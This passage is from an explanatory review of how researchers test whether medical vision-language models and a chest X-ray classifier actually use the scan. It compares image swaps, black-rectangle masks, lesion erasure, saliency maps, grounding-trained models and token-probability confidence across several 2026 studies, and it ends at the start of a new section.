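Current commercial models show a milder version of this gap. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4. When the researchers replaced 183 medical images with a plain grey picture, no model reported the finding, and each responded with a request for a better image. When they used software to erase only the lesion from the same 183 images, the models still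 reported it in 42.1% to 56.8% of cases. A test with only blank images would have suggested that the models depended entirely on the image.

The way a researcher removes the image can also change which model seems to depend on it more. Zafar and colleagues gave 400 medical questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to a version of it trained further on medical images and questions.

| Image condition | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Version with further training |
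|---|---|---|
| Real image | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| Blank image | 43.5% | 46.3% |
| No image | 34.5% | 54.8% |

Both models lose about 13 points when the image is blank. With no image, the original model loses 22 points, while the one with further training loses only 4. Testing with blank images alone would not have revealed this difference. The further training may have made the model better at guessing from the text, as Zafar and colleagues suspect.

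### Sorting the systems

The revised version puts each system into one of three categories, based only on the two swaps:

- A system **uses the image** if its SSP is above zero and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.
- It **ignores the image** if its OFR is exactly 0% and its UAR exactly 100%, each on at least 100 correct answers.
- Any other system is **unstable**, because its answers change without reliably following the label.

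To get the interval, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of patients from the question set, allowing the same patient to appear more than once in a sample, and recalculated SSP for each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For Mistral-Small-4-119B, SSP was 1.4 points with an interval from −1.0 to 3.9, so the system is unstable. The researchers fixed the rule before they ran the opposite-label swap, so they could not adjust it to suit the results.

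The June version relied mainly on the masks. A system counted as using the image if its CGR was reliably above zero and its IS was at least 90%. It counted as unstable if its IS was below 70%, and as ignoring the image if no mask or same-label swap changed any answer.

This rule needed boxes, which most collections of scans don't have. It also left few correct answers to test for a system that rarely answers "Yes", because "Yes" is the correct answer to every question with a box. Mistral had only 25, which was why the June version labeled Mistral unstable. It has 800 correct answers to test under the opposite-label swap.

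The June rule also had no category for a system with an IS between 70% and 90%. No system fell in that range when the second rectangle was in the corner. With the mirrored rectangle, MedGemma-1.5-4B has an IS of 84.7%, so it would have no category under the June rule, even though the model is the same.

A more basic problem is that a reader can use the whole scan and still give the same answer when one region is hidden. In the June version, two board-certified radiologists also answered questions about masked scans. One of them changed no answers under either mask, but that doesn't mean this radiologist ignored the scans.

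The swap rule is an improvement, but the "uses the image" label is still easy to get. With an interval as narrow as Mistral's, an SSP of about 3 points would qualify a model that was barely better than chance on the new scans. The category for ignoring the image is very strict, since a single changed answer excludes a system. The size of the SSP is therefore more informative than the label.

### Saliency maps

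A saliency map is a heat map over the scan that brightly colours the areas a calculation identifies as most important to the model's output. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates this importance from how sensitive the output is to image features inside the model. Unlike a swap rate, a saliency map gives a doctor an image to look at for each patient. However, the areas where the model attends may not be what its answer depends on.

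Some saliency maps fail simple checks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes earlier experiments in which certain methods were insensitive to the model's parameters or to its labels. A map that looks much the same after the model's parameters are scrambled can't explain well how the model works. In another experiment, researchers removed the features the maps ranked highest and retrained the models. Several methods did little better than random rankings.

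*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heat maps from medical vision-language models and chest X-ray classifiers in three ways. It compared the bright areas with a radiologist's boxes and with boxes placed elsewhere, measured their overlap with detailed outlines of the findings, and hid small patches of the image to see whether hiding the bright ones affected the answer most. The maps from every vision-language model failed at least one test, while those from the classifiers passed all three.

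Even for classifiers, saliency maps may do little to help catch mistakes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined 303,768 decisions from each of two models. Grad-CAM located the finding at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The researchers also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and added this measure to an error detector that used the model's confidence. It never improved the detector's score by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one of the models, concentrated maps tended to accompany correct answers at one hospital and errors at another.

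The best evidence on vision-language models comes from scans where researchers had already confirmed which region the model's answer depended on. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used an image editor called RadEdit to remove a finding from the marked region. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer after this edit, and kept its answer when they edited the background instead. They then tested 11 methods for finding this region and judged none reliable.

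One method highlighted all of the marked evidence on a set of scans from the VinDr-CXR collection, but only by highlighting nearly everything. The evidence made up less than 8% of the highlighted area.

### Removing only the finding

The ideal test would compare a model's answers on two scans that are identical except for the finding. Swapping in another patient's scan changes more than the finding, and covering the disease with a black rectangle also hides healthy tissue. In the revised version of their paper, Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that realistically editing the finding out of the scan would be a more faithful test.

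Gurram and colleagues come close to that ideal with colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. They used a program called LaMa to fill the lesion with plausible tissue, then made a control image by filling an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion alone. Their evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) subtracts one result from the other:

ESG = (share of erased images where the model does not report the finding) − (share of control images where it does not)

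Here, a model counts as not reporting the finding if it says the finding is absent or refers the case to a doctor. The subtraction works as in GSP, and a model that always gives the same answer or reacts only to signs of editing scores zero. The nine commercial models still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the 219 images from which it had been erased, with gaps of 27 to 47 points.

Some of those reports may have been correct, because about half of the questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, and the image could have contained another one. When the question named the finding, the rates ranged from 37.7% to 53.5%. The editing also left traces of disease in some images. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images they reviewed. On the other 20, the models reported the finding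 43.3% of the time, so imperfect editing doesn't explain the whole result. But with so few images, the confidence interval is wide, from 31.7% to 56.1%.

Blacking out part of an image sometimes works better than editing it realistically. Xiong and colleagues developed a method for finding the region a model's answer depends on, which hides one anatomical region at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. The average overlap between the regions it found and the radiologists' boxes (shared area divided by combined area) was 37.9% when they blacked out a rectangle and 32.3% when they used RadEdit. One possible reason is that a rectangle certainly removes the evidence, while an edit may leave some behind. A rectangle is still a poor substitute for a realistic edit when testing whether a model would answer correctly about a healthy patient, because no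 healthy patient's image has a blacked-out rectangle.

A model can also learn to do well on edited images without getting better at real ones. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in the same way as those in the test. Its gap was 76 points, far above those of the commercial models. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from one patient's video, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. The gap fell to 24 points, the same as for the model they started from.

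Pairs like these avoid using another patient's image or an artificially edited one. They are easy to find in a colonoscopy video, where the camera moves past the polyp in seconds. For pneumonia, a researcher would need scans from before and after the patient recovered, and these may differ in other ways, such as a chest tube that has since been removed.

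## Which models used the image, and how far can the grounding rates be trusted?

In the revised version of their study, Lotfinia and colleagues found that four of their eight systems used the image: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and the RAD-DINO classifier. LLaVA-Med-7B did not, and the two text-only controls had no image to use. Mistral-Small-4-119B was unstable.

The swap and mask tests rank the four image-using systems very differently. The classifier came first on the swaps and last on the masks, so the two kinds of test can't both be measuring how much a system uses the scan.

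### Results of the image swaps

The main set in this table is the revised version's 1,852 questions about findings. CheXpert is the repeat on the Stanford scans.

| System | OFR, main set | OFR, CheXpert | UAR, CheXpert | SSP, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 59.5% | 68.6% | 82.9% | 51.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 59.6% | 75.6% | 34.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 51.4% | 79.3% | 30.8 |
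| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 49.6% | 76.7% | 26.3 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 8.7% | 92.1% | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B and both text-only controls | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

On the main set, the classifier kept 82% of its correct answers when the new scan had the same label, and its SSP is 41.8 points. Qwen3-VL-32B kept about 74% and has an SSP of 22.7, the lowest of the four. SSP is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so these scores correspond to balanced accuracies of about 71% and 61% on the replacement scans, which means the systems use the scan but often misread it.

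The four systems kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers when the new scan had the opposite label. Those answers may still have depended on the scan, because OFR cannot separate a model that ignored the new scan from one that used it and got it wrong. The classifier, for example, receives no question and calculates every answer from the image, yet it also kept 40% of its correct answers. It must have misread many of the replacement scans or been biased toward one answer for some findings.

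All eight systems fell into the same categories on CheXpert. The two text-only controls were bound to do so, so the useful evidence comes from the other six. CheXpert's scans came from a different hospital, but software again extracted the labels from reports, and its mistakes could affect both datasets in the same way.

The classifier's lead calls for some caution because the researchers fitted it separately for each collection, which gave it an advantage over the other systems on CheXpert. They also used more than 80% of the main set's replacement scans to fit it. Memorization probably doesn't explain the result, though, because on the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR questions, the classifier's balanced accuracy was lower on original scans from the fitting data (61.9%) than on the others (66.9%).

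OpenAI's GPT-5 appears only in the June version, where it had a CGR of 24.5%, an IS of 90.3% and a UAR of 75.4%. The researchers classed it as using the image. They left closed models out of the revised version because the confidence analysis needs token probabilities and every run needs fixed settings. They therefore never tested GPT-5 with the opposite-label swap, so it has no SSP.

### Results of the masks

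When the researchers blacked out the radiologist's box, most correct answers stayed the same. The table gives the revised version's results for the 452 MS-CXR questions. GSP uses the mirrored rectangle as its control.

| System | Correct answers tested | CGR | IS, corner | IS, mirrored | GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 373 | 33.5% | 94.4% | 84.7% | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 352 | 29.8% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 19.8 |
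| Qwen3-VL-32B | 325 | 17.5% | 90.2% | 86.5% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 430 | 6.3% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 3.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 25 | 40.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | −8.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B and both text-only controls | 141 to 447 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Mistral has the highest CGR, but covering the marked region changed its "Yes" answers no more often than covering other parts of the image. It answered "Yes" to only 25 of the 452 questions. Ten of those answers changed when the rectangle covered the marked region, 11 when it covered the far corner, and 12 when it covered the mirrored position. Mistral nearly always answers "No", and it seems that almost any change to the image can return it to that answer. The researchers needed IS to distinguish this from grounding, because CGR alone would rank Mistral as the best-grounded model.

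Qwen3-VL-32B has a milder version of the same problem. Its CGR was 17.5%, but 13.5% of its correct answers also changed when the rectangle was on the other side of the chest, leaving a GSP of 4.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 8.0). Some of the changes in that 13.5% could be legitimate if the disease affected both lungs.

CGR also changes with small changes to the set-up. Telling the models "You are a radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray" raised Qwen's CGR from 17.5% to 22.4%. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 scans at a higher resolution, MedGemma's CGR fell from 37.3% to 30.6%. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little.

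The categories apply only to the default prompt, because the researchers didn't repeat the swaps with other wordings. With a shorter prompt that didn't ask for a single word, LLaVA-Med-7B gave a usable answer to only 1.5% of the 452 questions. Each was a "No" that the software had extracted from a sentence such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

### The same model can pass on one finding and fail on another

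An overall CGR averages across findings on which the systems behave very differently. These are the revised version's rates for the four image-using systems:

| Finding | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-VL-32B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | RAD-DINO classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 48.0% | 3.0% | 35.1% | 1.0% |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 9.2% | 32.7% | 37.7% | 1.4% |
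| Edema | 50.0% | 29.6% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity (any abnormal pale area) | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pleural effusion | 5.9% | 25.0% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Pneumonia | 46.2% | 34.5% | 53.1% | 17.4% |
| Pneumothorax | 2 answers | 1 answer | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The masking and swap tests gave consistent results for atelectasis. Qwen, MedGemma and the classifier answered "Yes" to all 35 questions and never changed their answer when the box was hidden. Under the opposite-label swap, three of the four image-using systems changed only 2.3% to 5.7% of their correct answers. These systems apparently answer "Yes" about atelectasis almost regardless of what the scan shows, even though they count as using the image overall.

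For consolidation, each of the four systems changed at least two-thirds of its correct answers under the opposite-label swap. But when the researchers hid the marked region, Gemma changed only 9.2% and the classifier 1.4%. These two systems' answers therefore depended on something in the scan that was still visible around the hidden rectangle.

CGR doesn't count the cases a model misses. Qwen reported only one of the 37 marked pneumothorax cases, but that answer changed under the mask, so its CGR for pneumothorax is 100%. A doctor would care much more about the 36 missed cases than about that score.

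### Why the classifier's CGR is only 6.3%

The classifier is the strongest evidence against reading CGR as the share of answers that came from the image. The image is its only input, and it has the best balanced accuracy and the highest SSP, yet 94% of its correct answers stay correct after masking.

Part of the explanation is how the classifier reaches an answer. RAD-DINO condenses the whole scan into 768 numbers, and a simple formula for each finding converts them into a probability. The classifier answers "Yes" when the probability is at least 50%. Suppose it gives a 95% probability of pleural effusion, and covering the marked region lowers this to 65%. The region mattered, but the answer is still "Yes", so CGR counts it as unchanged. CGR detects evidence only when covering it reverses the answer.

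The rest of the scan can also contain enough evidence for the answer, as with edema in both lungs or a second patch of pneumonia. The classifier may also use features of the whole image that no single rectangle would hide, such as brightness, the patient's position or the presence of tubes.

A second box left uncovered can also lower CGR. On the 276 questions with a single box, Gemma's CGR rises from 29.8% to 37.6%, and Qwen's falls to 13.3%. The classifier's rises only from 6.3% to 7.4%, so uncovered boxes can't be the main reason for its low rate.

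Cardiomegaly is an especially useful test because the evidence is in one obvious place. The researchers covered the heart on 100 scans, and the classifier changed its answer on one of them. The classifier may have used other signs of heart disease. The mask is also flawed, because a black rectangle drawn to fit an enlarged heart is large, and a system could still judge the heart's size from it.

The reverse experiment, which keeps only the marked region, supports the idea that useful evidence lies outside the box. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 589 questions about anatomy and abnormalities from SLAKE, a collection of radiology images with boxes around the organs. When they cropped each image to the correct box, GPT-5.5's accuracy on short-answer questions fell from 84.8% to 66.8%. Three other commercial models lost between 0.9 and 11.5 points.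 Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to missing context, but acknowledge that the cropping itself may have confused the models. They didn't compare the result with a random crop of the same size.

A high CGR, on the other hand, may partly reflect a reaction to the unfamiliar black rectangle. MedGemma's 69.7% for edema is the highest reliable figure in the table of findings, but the control rectangle also had its largest effect on edema. Covering the mirrored position changed between 33% and 58% of the three vision-language models' correct edema answers. Depending on where MedGemma falls in that range, its GSP for edema is between 12 and 36 points.

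### Are the boxes in the right place?

CGR assumes that the radiologist's box covers the evidence. Two radiologists checked this for the revised version by rating 120 boxes, 15 for each finding. A box counted as accurate if it covered the finding's primary location. One radiologist rated 58 boxes as accurate and the other rated 47, with 40 boxes in common.

Both radiologists rated all 15 cardiomegaly boxes as accurate, which is unsurprising because the heart is easy to find. Of the other 105 boxes, they rated 43 and 32 as accurate. For edema, each rated at most one box as accurate. Boxes that weren't rated accurate may still have been partly useful, since the radiologists could rate a box as partial if it missed important regions or included a lot of unrelated anatomy. Where a finding had two boxes, either one might be reasonable as half of the pair but fail on its own.

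A misplaced box would lower a model's CGR even if the model used the scan correctly. To check the size of this effect, the researchers used the 100 scans with a finding from their comparison with radiologists. One radiologist had rated the boxes on 50 of these scans as accurate. The three image-using vision-language models had CGRs of 20.5% to 27.7% on all 100 scans and 18.9% to 35.9% on the 50 with accurate boxes, so their rates were still low when the boxes were accurate.

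Comparing CGRs is therefore nearly meaningless for edema, but has a sounder basis for cardiomegaly. For both findings, a low CGR is weak evidence that a model ignored the scan. A high CGR with a high IS is stronger evidence that the model used the scan, because it is difficult to get both without some sensitivity to the marked region.

### Portable scans have lower grounding rates

All four image-using systems had a higher CGR on PA scans than on AP scans, which hospital staff often take at the bedside of sicker patients. Only Gemma's difference (72.1% on PA scans and 21.0% on AP scans) was statistically significant. The June version had a similar result and concluded that the models grounded their answers least on the scans where grounding mattered most. The revised version withdraws that conclusion because the PA and AP scans contain different mixes of findings.

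The mix of findings probably explains little of the gap between Gemma's CGRs for PA and AP views. Cardiomegaly, for which Gemma has a high CGR, makes up 30% of the PA cases and 20% of the AP cases. If Gemma's CGR for each finding were the same in both views, the different mixes would produce a gap of only about 5 points. The actual gap is 51 points.

Even so, Gemma may not be using AP scans any less. Sicker patients tend to have more disease and equipment outside the box, so more evidence remains visible when the box is hidden. That evidence could lower Gemma's CGR on these scans, just as it lowers the classifier's.

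The revised version also reports a higher OFR for Gemma on PA scans (58.3%) than on AP scans (50.9%), and for patients under 50 (61.2%) than for those 70 and over (48.3%). These differences cannot show that Gemma reads some patients' scans better than others', because each swap uses a scan from a different patient, who may be any age, and the scan may be any view. Apart from chance, the differences can only come from which findings and correct answers are common in each group.

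### What a good SSP leaves open

SSP avoids the problems with boxes and black rectangles, but a shortcut can still earn a good score.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to the pleural effusion question whenever it detects a tube or wire, and "No" otherwise. If 65% of patients with an effusion have a tube or wire, compared with 35% of patients without an effusion, the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 65%. Its SSP is 30 points, about the same as MedGemma's on CheXpert, even though it does not detect the fluid itself.

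A model could score nearly as high as Qwen using beam direction alone. On scans with the same mix of views as the 200 in the comparison with radiologists, a model that answered "Yes" to every AP view would have an SSP of 19, compared with Qwen's 22.7. Researchers could match replacement scans on support devices as well as view, because MIMIC-CXR labels them, but each extra condition leaves fewer suitable scans.

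Diseases that occur together are harder to deal with. Heart failure often causes an enlarged heart, edema and pleural effusions in the same patient. A model that recognized only the enlarged heart would do better than chance on questions about all three. Its SSP for edema would be positive, even though its answers would depend on a different real finding in the scan, the enlarged heart.

### What other audits found

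The revised version covers only open-weight models, the newest from April 2026. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, most of them commercial, on 300 cases from four public sources of medical images. Radiologists wrote or checked the questions. Each question had five possible answers, including one that let the model reject the question or report that the image was inadequate.

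In one test, the model was supposed to reject a false premise in the question, such as a finding that was not in the image. In another, the researchers greyed out the relevant region, and the model was supposed to report that the evidence was missing. They also greyed out everything except that region, and the normal answer was then correct. Their grounding measure, VGR, is accuracy with only that region visible minus accuracy with it hidden.

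| | Accuracy on original questions | False premises not rejected | VGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% | +22.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 37.2% | +41.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% | +12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% | +49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% | +3.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 43.3% | 43.0% | +28.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 31.7% | 51.7% | −27.1 |

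The results are clearest for questions with false premises. Even Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reject the premise in more than a fifth of them, nearly four times the radiologist's rate. On the questions where a mistake would be most dangerous, Claude Opus 4.7 failed 28.4% of the time and GPT-4o failed 68.9% of the time.

VGR is much harder to interpret. The radiologist and GPT-4o have almost the same score for opposite reasons. The radiologist was usually right whether the region was visible or hidden, so the difference in accuracy was small, and a reader who was always right would score zero.

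A model that ignores the image, and so gives the same answer whichever region is grey, can also have a high VGR. If it picks the normal answer on 43% of questions and the refusal on 15%, its accuracy is 43% with the region visible and 15% with the region hidden, for a VGR of +28. This could explain why LLaVA-Med-7B scores +28.6 even though Lotfinia and colleagues found that it answered "Yes" whatever image it received. Alternatively, the five-option format might have led it to use the image more. VGR doesn't show which explanation is right.

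The problem carries over to *MedVIGIL*'s composite score, on which the radiologist gets 83.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 leads the models with 69.2. For every system in the study, the grounding part of the composite is the average of VGR + 50 and accuracy with the region hidden:

½ × (accuracy with only the region visible − accuracy with it hidden + 50 + accuracy with it hidden) = ½ × (accuracy with only the region visible + 50)

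Accuracy with the region hidden cancels out of the grounding part of the composite, so that part gives no credit for detecting that the evidence is missing, and a perfect reader could score only 75 out of 100 on it. The separate results are more useful than the composite.

Another way to test a model is to ask it to mark where something is in the image. Chen and colleagues gave several models 418 requests such as "Locate the liver" and measured how much the models' boxes overlapped the correct ones. Drawing the same box in the centre of every image would have scored 10%, and MedGemma-4B scored only 5%. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average overlap of 24%, yet it answered most questions about these images correctly. A model that draws poor boxes may still have used the image, and an accurate box wouldn't prove that the answer came from the area inside it.

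A model's written explanation is also weak evidence that it used the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions. In 68% to 74% of responses, the explanation described something visual that the question hadn't mentioned. In more than half of those responses, the model gave the same answer after they changed the image. They counted these cases, 38% to 43% of all responses, as hallucinated visual reasoning.

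The name is harsher than the measurement justifies. As with the same-label swap, an unchanged answer may be correct for the new image, so the rates of 38% to 43% include some sound reasoning as well as invented reasoning.

It is also unclear how the images were changed. *Beyond Accuracy* describes replacing each image with another from the same benchmark. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, a later paper from an overlapping team, describes cutting the original image into small squares and rearranging them. The two papers report matching accuracies and rates of unchanged answers for the same three models, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. This matters because a scrambled image is a much less realistic test than another patient's scan.

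### Does training for grounding improve image reading?

In the later paper, Zafar and colleagues trained CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to do well on a grounding metric. During training, the model received 1 point for a correct answer and another half point if its answer changed when they swapped in a similar-looking image labelled with a different answer.

| On the same 400 questions | Original model | CORAL |
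|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Same answer after the image was scrambled | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Right with the real image, wrong with the scrambled one | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| Wrong with the real image, right with the scrambled one | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The bonus was meant to make CORAL's answers more sensitive to the image, but they became less sensitive, even though the model became more accurate. Accuracy without the image rose by 16 points, more than twice the gain with the image. Much of the improvement could therefore come from better guessing, especially as some of the training data came from the same benchmarks as the test questions.

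The last two rows are more encouraging. Scrambling the image changed fewer answers, but when it did change one, the real image was more likely to have helped. The ratio of helpful to harmful cases rose from about 2 to nearly 4. The overall benefit of the real image over the scrambled one rose from 12.8 to 16.5 points, an increase too small to rule out chance.

The design of the bonus may explain the mixed result. The model gets the half point for any change in its answer, including from right to wrong. The "different answer" also belongs to the question that originally came with the second image. Two scans could therefore have different answers because one question was about the liver and the other about the heart. A model asked about the liver in both scans could correctly give the same answer and miss the bonus. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00, the maximum, so they may have been the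 same picture with two different questions.

Training on boxes had a clearer effect on the boxes themselves. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical answers alone, it stopped producing usable boxes, with none in 418 attempts. When they added correct boxes as about 15% of the training examples, its average overlap on images it had not seen in training reached 36%, higher than that of any untrained model.

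Better pointing didn't clearly lead to better answers. On the short-answer questions, accuracy was 78.4% after training with correct boxes and 79.7% after training with randomly shuffled boxes. On the open-ended questions, the model did slightly better after training with correct boxes, scoring 83.0% against 80.3%. The model had learned to point and to answer, but the researchers didn't test whether its answers depended on the regions it pointed to.

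MedScope-4B's much weaker results on unedited colonoscopy frames show a real risk of improving only the metric. Newer methods use more elaborate rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) describes MedPACT, which rewards a model for looking at parts of an image that help with its later decisions as well as its current answer.

A fair test of any of these methods would use an intervention that was not used in training. For example, a model trained with black rectangles should also have a higher SSP on real scans from another hospital. CORAL comes closest to such a test because it was trained with swapped images and evaluated with scrambled ones. With the scrambled images, its answers changed less often than before.

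## Can a model's confidence reveal an ungrounded answer?

A grounding audit needs replacement scans with known labels, and the mask tests also need boxes drawn by a radiologist. A doctor with one new patient has neither. If a model's confidence were lower whenever its answer didn't come from the scan, the doctor would know which answers to check. Lotfinia and colleagues reported this pattern in the June version of their study, for models that use the image. Their revised version reports the opposite, and the June result probably came from how they calculated confidence.

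### Two kinds of confidence

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 72% and "No" 18%, with the other 10% spread over other tokens. Researchers usually ignore the other tokens and rescale:

P(Yes) = 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.18) = 80%

The model answers "Yes" with 80% confidence. If the two probabilities were swapped, P(Yes) would be 20%, and the model would answer "No", again with 80% confidence.

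Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the token probability. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt's wording, the output format and the training rewards can all affect the stated number. Its advantage is that anyone can ask for it, whereas some commercial systems don't give users the token probabilities.

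Lotfinia and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities. The brain MRI and mammography studies described below used the numbers models gave for their confidence, so their results are not directly comparable with Lotfinia's.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

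ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a separate measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

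Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six correct answers | 60% | 99% |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 60% | 92% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A's average confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence in individual answers doesn't help identify the mistakes. Model B's confidence is much too high, but a doctor who checked its four least confident answers would find all of its mistakes.

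Neither measure tests grounding. If 80% of the patients on a ward have pneumonia, a model that answers "Yes" for every patient with 80% confidence has an ECE of 0 without using the scans. Good calibration requires high confidence in ungrounded answers if they are usually right.

In the revised version, ECE ranged from 0.139 for the RAD-DINO classifier to 0.505 for LLaVA-Med-7B, whose wrong answers had an average confidence of 98.0%. The AUROCs in that version measure how well P(Yes) separates questions whose correct answer is "Yes" from those whose correct answer is "No", not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The text-only MedGemma-27B scored 0.588 on this measure, so a model can score above 0.5 without an image.

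### Why the result reversed between versions

Lotfinia and colleagues counted a correct answer as grounded if it changed when they blacked out the radiologist's box, the same test they used for CGR. The table shows the average confidence for each group in the two versions.

| System | June, grounded | June, ungrounded | Revised, grounded | Revised, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.5% | 45.6% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
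| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 44.6% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 62.1% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 67.4% | 72.7% | 68.7% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 48.6% | not tested | not tested |

Lotfinia and colleagues concluded from the June figures for the four vision-language models that confidence can flag ungrounded answers, but only in models that use the image. In the revised version, all four image-using systems have lower confidence on grounded answers than on ungrounded ones. The gap ranges from 1.8 points for Gemma to 22.5 for the classifier. Average confidence on grounded answers barely changed between versions, so nearly all of the reversal comes from a change in confidence on ungrounded answers.

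The methods sections differ in two ways that could explain this. The June text describes confidence as the probability of the model's answer, but its equation gives P(Yes) even when the model answers "No". The revised version uses P(Yes) for a "Yes" and 1 − P(Yes) for a "No".

The June version also put all other correct answers in the ungrounded group, including answers to questions that had no box and so were never tested with a mask. Of the 1,580 answers in Gemma's ungrounded group, only 247 had stayed the same under a mask. The other 1,333 had never been tested with one, and many of those were correct "No" answers. The revised version compares only MS-CXR answers, where every question has a box and the correct answer is always "Yes".

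An invented example shows how large an effect this could have. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in every answer it gives. It has 100 grounded correct answers, all "Yes", so their average P(Yes) is 95%. Its ungrounded group has 40 correct "Yes" answers and 60 correct "No" answers, and P(Yes) for each "No" is 5%:

average P(Yes) = (40 × 95% + 60 × 5%) ÷ 100 = 41%

The grounded answers appear to have 54 points more confidence, although the model's confidence never varied.

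This explanation is an inference from the methods, but the June numbers support it. A model choosing between "Yes" and "No" picks the more probable one, so its confidence in its answer can't be much below 50%. The lowest value in the revised version is 49.9%. Averages of 45.6% and 44.6% are therefore too low to be confidence in the chosen answer.

GPT-5 returned token probabilities for "Yes" but not for "No". Its average confidence on ungrounded answers was 48.6%, with a standard deviation of 50.0 points. Counting every "Yes" as 100% and every "No" as 0% would produce that spread, and the 48.6% would then be the share of ungrounded answers that were "Yes".

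Limiting the comparison to MS-CXR would have removed the June gap, even with the old equation. Both definitions of confidence give the same number for a "Yes" answer.

### Why grounded answers have lower confidence

The mask test would tend to produce the revised result even if models were no less confident when they use the scan, because an answer near the 50% threshold is easier to change.

Suppose a classifier gives one patient a 70% probability of pneumonia and another 95%, and covering the marked region cuts the odds of pneumonia to a quarter in both cases. The first patient's probability falls to 37%, so the answer changes to "No" and counts as grounded. The second patient's falls only to 83%, so the answer stays "Yes" and counts as ungrounded.

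The RAD-DINO classifier's results fit this account. The 27 correct answers that changed under the mask had an average confidence of 68.7%, compared with 91.2% for the 403 that didn't. Severe disease could also widen the gap, because it can raise a system's confidence and leave more evidence visible outside the box.

So the revised result is good evidence that high confidence is not a sign of grounding, as this test measures it, but weak evidence that using the scan makes a model less confident. Measuring how far the answer's probability falls when the mask is applied, rather than whether the answer changes, would reduce the problem. Lotfinia and colleagues could also compare confidence between answers that did and didn't change under the opposite-label swap, which removes all of the patient's original evidence.

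The averages also suggest that filtering by confidence could discard many grounded correct answers while keeping many mistakes. Qwen's confidence averaged 82.3% on grounded correct answers and 87.1% on incorrect ones. For the classifier, the figures were 68.7% and 80.7%. The incorrect answers come from the whole question set, however, so some of the difference may reflect the questions. Comparing confidence between models is no more reliable as a test of grounding, since the text-only MedGemma-27B averaged 92.6% confidence on its correct MS-CXR answers.

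### Does confidence fall when the image changes?

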